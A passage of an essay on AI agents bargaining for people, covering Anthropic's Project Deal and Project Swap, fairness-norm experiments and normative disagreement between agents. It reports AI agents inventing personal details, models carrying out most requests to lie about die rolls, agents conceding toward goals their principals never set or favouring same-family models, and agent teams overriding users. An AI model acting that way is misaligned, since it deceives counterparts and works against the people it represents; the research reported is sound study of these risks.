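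Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, both close to the midpoint of 4. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made for them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

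Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise that they are worse off. This is plausible, but 28 people are too few to show it. A standard test would detect a preference only if at least 20 of them preferred the same model. Even if 65 per cent of people in general preferred what Opus got them, a test of this size would miss that preference about seven times in ten. The stakes were also low. Someone who made five deals through Haiku would have lost about $13 on prices, and might not have cared if one of the deals got them something they really wanted.

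In one respect, though, the survey made the disadvantage easier to notice than it would be in real life. Participants saw their results from all four markets, so the ruby's owner could see that it had sold for $65 in one and $35 in another. Normally she would know only that it had sold for $35. Similarly, if the seller of the used bicycle, who would take $40 from a dealer, learns that her agent got $42 from the student, she can't tell that he would have paid $70.

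Norms of restraint depend on people punishing those who break them, and people can only punish conduct they know about. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that people will never see most exchanges between agents, only their outcomes. A seller who haggles for herself notices a suspicious story about a rival offer, but if her agent accepts the story, she may never hear it.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes full delegation from two other ways to use an agent: as an adviser, which proposes moves for the principal to accept or reject, and as a coach, which criticises the principal's own proposals. With either, the principal still sees the offers and can object to a trick, but she also has to spend time on the negotiation, which many people would like to avoid.

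### What principals pass on

Some participants in Project Deal wanted a gentle agent. Mark said he would be trading with coworkers and wanted them to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". But Brian told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

The instructions people gave their agents had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold, the prices those items fetched, or how much people paid for others' items. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions did get about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic took this into account, the difference shrank to about a dollar, which could easily be due to chance.

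Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the comparison has two weaknesses. People got Opus at random but chose their own instructions, so those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed in other ways. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on what buyers paid is also very imprecise. Buyers with aggressive agents paid 56 cents more on average, but the margin of error includes a saving of about $3, more than Opus saved its buyers.

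Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's demographic characteristics and the way they instruct their agents affect how well the agents perform. Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is in some tension with this finding. Liang and Xu summarise the same work as showing that the outcomes of delegated bargaining still vary substantially from one principal to another.

The asking prices in Project Deal suggest one way to reconcile these findings. A person can influence a deal through the prices she gives her agent as well as through how she tells it to behave. Suppose two people own identical bicycles. A confident seller tells her agent to ask for 80 dollars and accept no less than 60, while a modest one tells hers to ask for 50 and accept 40. Even if the two agents are equally skilled and polite, the confident seller will probably either get more or fail to sell. An agent can haggle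 for someone who is bad at it, but if she undervalues her bicycle, the agent will start by asking too little.

### Books, and goals nobody assigned

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) reported a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and traded with one another. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer book they would enjoy.

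Each participant also ranked ten books, which let the researchers check how well the agent understood its principal. The agent's ranking put a pair of books in the same order as the person's 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It found that the trading itself went well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals.

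The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal provides because the researchers varied the instructions themselves.

Agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better than others, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in the *Financial Times*. Some of the more cooperative agents made concessions, such as taking a book lower on their list, so that every agent could bring a book back to the person it represented.

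An agent that seeks a good result for everyone is pursuing a goal its principal may never have mentioned. The goal could come from instructions to cooperate, from the friendly setting of a swap among colleagues, or from training that encourages models to be considerate in general. Having the same agents trade for strangers, with no mention of cooperation, would help separate these explanations. The ping-pong balls in Project Deal are a simpler case. The agent that picked them was following instructions, because an employee called Mikaela had told it to buy itself a present for under $5.

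Whether the agents were wrong to make concessions depends on what their principals wanted. Mark would probably have approved, and many people would take their second choice of free book if it meant that a colleague didn't leave empty-handed, though they might feel differently about a salary. The concessions may also have hurt the principals less than it seems. The agents ranked about four in ten pairs of books in the wrong order, so an agent that gave up a book it ranked higher would sometimes have ended up with the one its principal preferred.

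*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), which tested five models in seven settings, found separate evidence that models act considerately towards other AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration, and was the most likely to support an agent working under it that expressed distress. It did more for others when it had to give up less to help, and when the recipient was a larger model or seemed more distressed. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed more consideration for models from their own family. The researchers measured only behaviour, and note that they could not easily tell whether concern for the other model caused it.

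If these tendencies carry over to bargaining, they could cost principals money. A firm could instruct its agent to plead hardship, as Rowan's cowboy did for fun, and win concessions from a sympathetic counterpart. The cowboy's plea had no apparent effect in the bicycle sale, where the price ended up exactly halfway between the two offers. Favouritism within a model family would be harder to spot. Two agents on the same model might go easy on each other when both principals wanted a hard bargain, and each principal would see only a quick, friendly deal. If agents often conceded out of kindness, their counterparts would learn to demand more, as in Young's model.

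### Mistakes that the principal pays for

An agent can also fail without any conflicting goal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied sales in which AI agents represented both consumers and merchants. Like Anthropic, they found that stronger models got better deals, but they also found failures such as overspending. If the student's agent pays 75 dollars for the used bicycle, the student would have done better to go to the shop himself.

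An agent can stay within budget and still buy something useless. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but hadn't learned from a ten-minute interview that he had one. Another agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a move to a new home. Anthropic calls such details confabulated, and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. This one did no harm, but in a sale, the same habit could lead an agent to invent a rival buyer, even if neither the agent nor its principal had planned to deceive anyone.

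Separate agents can also do badly as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The four simulated settings involved sharing things like a budget or a group food order, and the teams did worse in all four. Depending on the model and the task, the agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget, while food orders improved when agents had to read their messages before ordering.

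The case for sharing one agent is weaker for a buyer and a seller than for people sharing a food order, who mostly want the same thing. A buyer and a seller would still be tempted to mislead a shared agent about their limits.

### Will haggling return to shops?

Even a flawed agent can be useful if it is cheap enough. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues say agents will "dramatically" reduce transaction costs, meaning the time and trouble of finding, agreeing and completing a deal. In an earlier version of the work (2025), they argue that people will weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. Someone who hates haggling might gladly accept a slightly worse price to avoid it. Of the Project Deal participants whom Anthropic asked, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

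Bargaining may return to markets that now have fixed prices, if shops are willing to haggle. Haggling over a lamp takes up a customer's time and a shop assistant's, but agents could do it in seconds.

Suppose a shop buys lamps for $40 each. Half of its customers would pay up to $70 for one and the other half up to $60, and the shop can't tell them apart. At a fixed price of $60, everyone buys and the shop earns $20 per customer. At $70, it earns $30 from half of them, or $15 per customer, so it charges $60. If it haggles instead, the surplus is $30 with half of its customers and $20 with the rest. Let *s* be the share of the surplus that the shop wins and *c* its cost of haggling with one customer. It then earns

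25*s* − *c* dollars per customer

and prefers haggling only if this is more than 20. If an assistant's time costs $5 per customer, haggling can't beat the fixed price, even if the shop wins the entire surplus. If an agent costs almost nothing, the shop will prefer haggling once it expects to win more than 80 per cent of the surplus. An even split would earn it only $12.50.

In this example, even if agents make haggling easy, it returns only if the shop's agent is much better than its customers' agents. If it took 90 per cent of the surplus, the shop would earn $22.50 per customer. The keener customers would gain $3 each instead of $10, and the others would gain $2 instead of nothing. The shop would sell no extra lamps, so haggling would only redistribute money, mostly to the shop.

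Bargaining creates new value when a fixed price turns people away. Suppose a lamp costs the shop $40 and is priced at $60. A customer who would pay at most $50 won't buy it, but a negotiated sale would give the two sides $10 to share. A shop with many such customers has more reason to haggle, but customers who would have paid the full price will also send agents to ask for a discount. A fixed price protects the shop against this in the way Schelling described, because nobody can talk down a shop assistant who has no power to change the price.

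Purchases between firms are a more promising case because many of those prices are already negotiable. A retailer might save 2 per cent by renegotiating a $2,000 contract with a small supplier, but the $40 would hardly pay for an employee's time. Liang and Xu, citing a 2022 study by Van Hoek and colleagues, note that automation can extend bargaining to suppliers with whom a firm could not afford to negotiate individually. They add that this multiplies an agent's systematic errors as well as its gains. If the $40 comes entirely from the supplier, there is no overall gain, and the supplier may soon get its own agent.

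Car buyers already haggle, and companies now offer to do it for them. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, interviewed the head of CarEdge, which uses automated negotiation and pricing data to help customers get better prices from dealers. CarEdge has an obvious interest in people believing that its service works, and its customers may be people who would have shopped around anyway. A fair test would offer the agent to a random half of a group of buyers and compare what the two halves paid in total, including fees and financing. Project Deal did something similar for old bicycles and rubies, but independent results from dealerships are much harder to find than vendors' claims.

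Kern also points out that a dealer may control which prices it discloses, through which channels and on what conditions. If the dealer can withhold prices from an independent agent, the buyer may remain at a disadvantage however capable the agent is.

### Levelling up or falling behind

According to 凤凰网, Michelle Vaccaro, who led the international competition between negotiating agents, thinks capable models could give expert help to people who lack the time or money to learn negotiation or hire someone. But she also thinks the strongest agents could reinforce existing advantages if they go mostly to people with the most resources.

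People could gain from having an agent and still fall behind those with stronger ones. Project Deal compared a strong agent with a weak one but didn't compare either with a person haggling alone. A Haiku user who made $2.68 less on a sale than her Opus-using colleague might otherwise have left the item in a closet, in which case she still gained from having an agent. Falling behind matters more for an established seller in a competitive trade, because buyers' agents would take a little from her on every deal.

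In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast market of AI agents to emerge without anyone planning it, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They warn that it could worsen inequality, since what agents win and lose there would affect what people can afford. Giving everyone an equally good agent would help, but it would be expensive and hard to maintain as new models came out. The researchers also consider changing the market itself, for example by using auctions to allocate resources fairly.

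An auction can make an agent's skill less important. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to her, and a simple agent can do that as well as a sophisticated one. The seller also benefits without haggling. If the buyers who competed for the ruby when Opus was selling had bid in such an auction, Haiku's low opening price of $40 would have done the seller little harm. But an auction needs several bidders, and someone selling a used bicycle often has only one.

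## Do people hold agents to the norms they hold each other to?

A seller who notices an agent's trick may still respond differently than she would to a person's. She might shrug off a low offer because a program cannot mean to insult her, or resent it more because somebody sent a program instead of talking to her. Her response matters because norms of restraint depend on people punishing those who break them. Economists study such responses with two simple games.

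### Dividing ten dollars

In the dictator game, one player receives $10 and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept a single dollar, so a proposer who expected this would offer no more.

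People rarely play this way. According to *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent of the money, and responders usually refuse offers of about 20 per cent. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. In a brain-imaging experiment reported in *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, responders refused 44 per cent of the offers that gave them less than the proposer, and about 3 per cent of the rest.

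Fear of refusal cannot explain why people also give money away in the dictator game. One explanation is that falling short of a norm is unpleasant. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe a model in which this cost grows with the square of the shortfall. If the norm is an equal split and the dictator gives *c* dollars, up to 5, her satisfaction is

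(10 − *c*) − γ(5 − *c*)²

where γ is the strength of her wish to follow the norm. She does best to give 5 − 1/(2γ) dollars, or nothing if that is negative. If γ is 0.25, she gives 3 dollars, and if it is 0.1 or less, she gives nothing. An agent that doesn't mind breaking norms has a γ of zero, so it needs some other reason to be fair.

The risk of refusal can give even a completely selfish and shameless agent a reason to offer half. For one of their experiments, de Melo and colleagues scripted a simulated responder. In terms of a $10 game, it always accepted $5 or more, accepted $4 three times in four and $2 one time in four, and refused anything below $2. A proposer facing this responder does best by offering $5 and keeping $5. Offering $4 earns $4.50 on average (0.75 × $6), and offering $2 earns only $2 (0.25 × $8).

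In a variant of the ultimatum game called the impunity game, the proposer keeps his share even if the responder refuses. The responder still gets nothing, so refusing is only a protest. When de Melo and colleagues had responders consider offers of 10 to 15 per cent, 68 per cent refused in the ultimatum game and 31 per cent in the impunity game. Many people will therefore give up money to express disapproval, even when the proposer loses nothing. But such a protest has no effect on an agent that cannot be shamed, unless the agent's principal hears about it.

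### What people think an agent should do

Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether people apply the same norms to a language model acting for someone as to a person acting directly. They used the economists Krupka and Weber's method for measuring norms. Participants rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating, so they have a reason to report what they think most people would say.

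In September 2025, a representative British sample of 1,153 people rated eleven ways to divide £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person made the decision, and half that the person had delegated it to a language model. In October, a representative American sample of 1,505 people rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. The game had three versions: both players were people, a model made the offer for someone, or a model answered an offer for someone.

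The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from −1 to 1, with neighbouring answers two thirds of a point apart. The table gives the change in the average rating when a model took a person's place. Asterisks mark changes that remained statistically significant after correction for eleven tests.

| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Giving it as dictator | Refusing it when a model offers it | Refusing it when a model does the refusing |
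|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17* | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21* | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20* | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12* | +0.12* | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15* | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17* | −0.01 |

Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate choice whether the dictator was a person or a model. But they rated the model's decision less appropriate than the person's for every amount given from nothing to £7, including an equal split. The effect is modest, with the largest drop about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers on the rating scale.

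Participants disapproved of low offers from a model, but they thought it no more appropriate to refuse them than to refuse the same offers from a person. They did think it more appropriate to refuse a generous offer when it came from a model. A model that offers 8 out of 10 leaves its principal with 2, and Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see this as unfair to the principal. Refusing is an odd remedy, because it leaves the principal with nothing, but the result still suggests that people expect an agent to look after its principal as well as to be fair to others. The language models that offered five chips for one in Qian and colleagues' trading game would not have met that standard.

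Niszczota and Antoniou had also predicted that people would object to a model refusing offers, since they see machines as tools that shouldn't punish anyone. But they found no overall difference between models and people in this role. The researchers conclude that people accept machines as second movers that enforce fairness, but are warier of machines that set the terms. One likely reason is that a responder can't take anything for its principal. It can only reject an offer, which loses its principal's share too, and the proposer could have avoided this by making a fair offer. However, refusals of the lowest offers were rated slightly lower when they came from a model, so the study may have missed a small objection.

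This is encouraging for negotiating agents. A seller's agent that walks away from an insulting offer would be enforcing a human norm in a way people seem to consider legitimate. But the participants were rating other people's imagined choices, and might respond differently with their own money at stake.

### How people treat machine bargainers

Early experiments suggested that people are lenient with machines. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that responders accepted unfair offers from a computer more readily than from a person, and argued that a computer's offer is less insulting because there is no intention behind it. But de Melo and colleagues point out that the participants may have thought the computer was choosing at random. In their own experiments, the agents carried out other participants' choices on their behalf. Responders accepted 52 per cent of the unfair offers from agents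 and 50 per cent of those from people in one experiment, and 49 and 51 per cent in another.

Responders were harsher in a more recent study, *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025). Over 21 rounds of the ultimatum game, people refused low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person. They refused high offers from an AI less often, which is the reverse of what Niszczota and Antoniou's participants considered appropriate. Perhaps people disapprove of an overgenerous agent in principle but still accept its offers.

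*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a negotiating agent, because ChatGPT made decisions for a real person who received the payoff. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games. In the ultimatum game, responders demanded about 1 per cent more from ChatGPT than from a person before accepting, and proposers offered about 6 per cent less when ChatGPT was the responder. In a trust game, 62 per cent trusted ChatGPT, compared with 74 per cent who trusted a person. In a prisoner's dilemma, 49 per cent cooperated with ChatGPT, compared with 56 per cent with a person.

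The participants punished low offers from ChatGPT slightly more than low offers from a person. The larger change was that they were less fair and less cooperative towards someone represented by ChatGPT. In half of the conditions, that person had answered seven questions about their character so that ChatGPT could decide as they would, but this made no difference to how the participants treated them.

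When participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards people, although they expected others to delegate. They also delegated slightly more often when nobody could tell, in 41 per cent of cases instead of 38. People may therefore drop a norm only with agents they can recognise. But Dvorak and colleagues observed this in a single session, and people who kept losing money to hidden agents might become more suspicious of everybody.

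Results also depend on whether a person benefits from what the machine earns. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies and found that they differed drastically in what participants learned about this. In the paper's own experiment with 1,198 people, participants showed more concern for a machine's payoff, and more reciprocity, when they knew that a person would receive the money. *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues) found that people generally treated algorithms and humans alike, but gave up more money when a human would benefit from the algorithm's earnings.

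Some researchers have found that people don't penalise agents for being machines. In an experiment by Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025), people treated AI and human agents similarly when distributing resources, and favoured those whose decisions matched their own. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that language-model agents won as much cooperation as people do if they acted fairly, but not if they were selfish or altruistic. A negotiating agent may therefore be able to earn normal treatment by acting fairly, but not by giving too much away.

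### What people ask their own agents to do

An agent's conduct also depends on its principal, who might feel some of the shame that the agent does not. De Melo and colleagues found that acting through an agent made people fairer. Proposers who programmed an agent offered an average of 7.2 out of 20 lottery tickets, compared with 6.4 for those who played directly. Responders who programmed an agent accepted 39 per cent of unfair offers, while those who answered directly accepted 62 per cent.

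The agents only carried out these choices. In a further experiment, people who wrote down their answer to every possible offer in advance accepted 46 per cent of unfair offers, almost the same as the 45 per cent for people who programmed an agent. People who answered offers directly accepted 60 per cent. Planning for every case seems to encourage people to choose a rule they can defend, while people responding to a low offer may just take the money.

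Firmness can prevent deals. De Melo and colleagues also had people sell mobile phones to a scripted buyer who made tough offers and conceded little. Of those who acted through an agent, 23 per cent reached a deal, compared with 44 per cent of those who negotiated directly. The researchers treat this as greater concern for fairness, but the sellers didn't know what the phones were worth to the buyer, so they couldn't know what a fair deal was. Some may just have found it easier to be greedy in advance.

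In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch found a similar effect in a dilemma where people could gain at a group's expense. In the first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, ninety-six people in groups of four decided ten times whether to run the air conditioning in a stopped car, which was comfortable but bad for the environment. Half of them programmed the car in advance, and these programmers turned the air conditioning off more often. In later experiments, the effect persisted when people could change their minds at any time, and whether or not the others cooperated.

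The researchers think this happens because programming makes short-term selfish rewards less salient. They had expected machine representatives to make people more selfish, as human intermediaries do, Gratch told the USC Institute for Creative Technologies in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). An independent experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, also found more cooperation when people had agents make their contributions to a common goal, although the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people.

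### When delegation makes people less honest

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect when people had a reason to lie. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents, and someone who reported a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them.

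| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The figures were almost the same in a second experiment in which people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method of cheating to the machine and avoid thinking of herself as a liar, whereas a participant who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has written down a lie.

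When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-rolling task, they did not ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human agent. In a second task, where they could hide taxable income, participants asked machines to declare slightly less of it than human agents, 82.9 per cent compared with 85.0.

The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-rolling task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on the particular lie to the end of the principal's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most, and general reminders about honesty reduced it less. All four models are now old, but newer ones also lied often in Zhu and colleagues' negotiations.

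A human representative thus gives the other side some protection, because the representative may refuse out of conscience to lie when asked. Machines might weaken this protection further if people can choose among them. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, principals who could see how agents had reported earlier rolls preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

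### Why the results point in opposite directions

Vague instructions explain part of the difference. In de Melo's bargaining games, participants chose the exact offer or answer themselves, so they couldn't blame the machine for a greedy one. The dial and the training examples made shifting the blame much easier. But planning for every case in advance evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Participants who told the machine what to report for each number were just as explicit as those in de Melo's games, yet they were less likely to be honest than participants who reported the rolls themselves.

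The starting points differed too. Nearly everyone who reported the die rolls in person was honest, so delegation could hardly have increased honesty. Proposers who played directly offered less than a third of the tickets, so there was plenty of room for offers to rise.

A third possibility is that delegation removes whatever people feel at the moment of decision. People in a hot car are tempted to turn on the air conditioning, and planning ahead weakens that temptation. With a die roll, a six pays the same whoever reports it, but lying in person is uncomfortable, and delegating the lie removes the discomfort. If this is right, people acting through a machine should behave better when deciding in the moment would have tempted them, and worse when embarrassment would have restrained them.

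A student buying a bicycle in person might accept a bad price just to end an awkward conversation with the owner, but hold out longer through an agent. He might also be too embarrassed to lie to her about having found a cheaper one. If he tells an agent to "get it as cheaply as you can", he never has to decide whether to lie, and the agent may do it for him. An experiment could separate these effects by giving bargainers the chance to invent a rival offer and varying whether they negotiate in person, give an agent exact rules or give it only a goal.

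### Who bears the sanction?

In recent experiments, people refused a machine's unfair offers at least about as often as a person's, so refusal can still restrain greedy offers from agents, at least when the responder can recognise them. Refusal is a much weaker sanction against lies, which are harder to recognise. The responder in an ultimatum game knows there are ten dollars to divide, but someone selling a bicycle doesn't know the buyer's limit, or whether the buyer's agent is telling the truth about a rival seller.

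Shame is more fragile. People could shame the principal for what the agent does, since they evidently consider the person behind a machine when that person receives its earnings. But this seems to make them more considerate of the machine's earnings, not necessarily more willing to punish. Niszczota and Antoniou's participants disapproved of a model's low offers as dictator, but did not think it more appropriate to refuse a model's low offers in the ultimatum game. De Melo and colleagues cite earlier work in which consumers were less angry about a steep rise in a drug's price when the company acted through an intermediary. A principal can also say, perhaps truthfully, that he never told the agent to lie, an excuse the law may or may not accept.

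A norm could break down even if acting through an agent removed only a small part of the shame people feel when they violate it. In the earlier example of invented rival offers, a lie gained the principal 10 dollars and the shame of lying was equivalent to losing 12, so lying would become worthwhile if using an agent removed just over a sixth of that shame.

People could also shift the blame to the company that made the agent. None of these games gave players a way to punish the maker, so they provide no evidence about whether people would try. A seller could refuse to deal with a particular company's agents, but she would need to know which company had made the one she was facing. She would also be punishing every principal who used that company's agents, including those who had asked them to be honest.

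On balance, the experiments suggest that people will keep enforcing norms about visible terms, such as insulting offers, but will be less effective at enforcing norms against lying. They also suggest that people will be somewhat less fair to anyone who sends a recognisable agent, which could weaken human negotiators' restraint even if the agents behaved impeccably.

Most of the evidence comes from short games between strangers who knew how much money there was and could not warn anyone else. The 21-round ultimatum game and the ten-round air-conditioning game are longer, but neither shows how people behave after months of dealing with agents. A better experiment would have the same sellers meet the same agents repeatedly, let the sellers share complaints and refuse further business, and record whether the sellers also became harsher or less honest with people.

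Commercial negotiations could provide field evidence. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* mentions that Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart. Walmart could randomly assign half of its suppliers to a human negotiator and half to an agent, use the same opening offers for both groups, and compare how often suppliers refused, padded their quotes or complained. If the opening offers differed, suppliers might respond more harshly to an agent because its offer was worse, rather than because they dislike machines.

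## What happens when bargainers disagree about what is fair?

Refusing an unfair offer enforces a norm only if both sides have roughly the same idea of fairness. In the ultimatum game they usually do, because half of the ten dollars is an obvious share. But many real deals have several defensible standards of fairness.

Suppose the student who wants the bicycle is short of money, so that a dollar matters twice as much to him as to the seller. She would still accept 40 dollars and he would still pay 70.

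| Standard | Price | Seller gains | Student gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 55 | 15 | 15 |
| Equal benefit, counting his dollars double | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Need: twice as much money for the poorer party | 50 | 10 | 20 |

All three prices are efficient, meaning that no other deal would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Equal benefit gives the student the least money, even though it sounds kind to him, because he needs fewer dollars to benefit as much as she does. If her agent insists on 60 because it equalizes benefit, and his insists on 50 because of his need, they make no deal and lose a surplus of 30 dollars, although neither has lied, bluffed or tried to take everything. Theory doesn't settle which price is fair, because Nash's solution has alternatives that rest on equally reasonable conditions.

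### Cooperative agents that fail together

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement. They distinguish three classes of game by how much of it each allows. In the examples below, two players each choose A or B and get nothing unless both choose the same option.

| Game | Both choose A | Both choose B |
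|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric bargaining | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric bargaining | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the pure coordination game, neither player cares which option they settle on. In the symmetric game they do care, but every impartial standard recommends tossing a coin, which treats them alike. In the asymmetric game, impartial standards recommend different solutions. Option A gives the larger total (5 against 4), while option B is better for whoever gets less (2 against 1). A coin toss gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their gains, as Nash's solution requires.

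Each of these standards is a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome for the group as a whole. Welfare functions can rule out some demands. If two players could receive either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no impartial function would favour the second outcome, so a player who insisted on it would just be greedy. But several reasonable outcomes often remain.

Stastny and colleagues trained simple agents to cooperate, then tested them both with their training partners and with agents from other training runs. The second test imitates two firms that develop negotiating agents separately and deploy them without agreeing on a standard. Some agents learned to maximise a welfare function chosen by the researchers and to punish partners who departed from the plan. Others had no explicit standard and learned by a method called LOLA, in which each agent takes account of how its behaviour affects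 what the other learns.

Agents from separate runs typically cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, both of which have only one outcome that counts as cooperation. They did much worse in a repeated version of the asymmetric game above and in a coin game with a similar conflict. Performance fell a little when unfamiliar agents had the same standard, and sharply when they had different ones. The LOLA agents had the same problem, because some pairs had learned to settle on A and others on B.

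In the second coin game, both players gain by stepping on a shared coin together, but one gains more. Always taking the shared coins gives the largest total, but a player who dislikes inequality would want the one who gains less to sometimes take a separate coin alone. On a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best result by at least one standard, agents with clashing standards scored 0.12 in one pair of roles and 0.92 when they swapped roles.

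The likely reason is that a clash does most harm when each agent holds the standard that favours it. An agent that gains more and wants the largest total treats the other's taking of separate coins as cheating, and punishes it. When each agent instead holds the standard that favours the other, both are content to give the other what it expects. Principals who choose their own agents' standards would probably create the harmful combination more often.

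### The price of flexibility

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can bargain by more than one standard of fairness, depending on the partner. Their version gives an agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. If the partner seems to be following a different function from the agent's current one, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes the partner only if a difference in standards does not explain the partner's behaviour.

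In the repeated asymmetric game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. In the second coin game, making one of the clashing agents flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was made flexible.

But a flexible agent ends up following a rigid agent's standard. The table shows the payoffs in the asymmetric game after the players have adjusted, assuming two flexible players choose a standard by tossing a coin.

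| | Player 2 accepts only B | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only A** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each player does better by being rigid if the counterpart is flexible, and flexible if the counterpart is rigid. With these payoffs, flexibility is the better choice only if the counterpart is rigid more than a third of the time. So every principal has some incentive to list only the standard that favours them, and if both do, they both get nothing.

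Better training cannot remove this trade-off. Stastny and colleagues proved that if two agents each follow a stable strategy for their own standard, then when those standards clash, neither agent can get more than the lower of its payoffs under the two standards. In this game, player 1 can get at most 2 and player 2 at most 1. If an agent is flexible enough to do better, its counterparts have a reason to exploit it.

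The agents in these experiments were small networks with access to each other's payoffs. Language models are trained on much of the same human writing, so they may disagree less about fairness. But a real negotiator rarely knows what a deal is worth to the other side, so it would have more trouble telling greed from an honest difference in standards of fairness.

### Conceding without rewarding pretence

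If an agent gives way whenever its counterpart claims a different idea of fairness, many counterparts will soon claim ideas that benefit them. In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a solution in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under his rule, an agent accepts a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would have under the deal the agent considers fair.

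Suppose a supplier can make a part for $8 and a factory would pay up to $12. The factory's agent thinks $10 is fair, and at that price an order of 100 parts would earn each side $200. The supplier insists on $11. If the agent orders 100 parts anyway, the supplier gains $300 and learns that insisting gets it a higher price. If the agent orders only 60, the supplier gains $180 and the factory $60. Both do better than with no deal, but the supplier gains less than the $200 it would have made by accepting $10.

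Yudkowsky adds that an agent using the rule must account for the other side's alternatives. If the supplier could sell the remaining 40 parts elsewhere for 11 dollars each, the smaller order would cost it nothing. He also suggests preparing a series of retreats, such as 100 for each side, then 98 for yourself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. If both sides do this and their ideas of fairness are not too far apart, they should meet in between.

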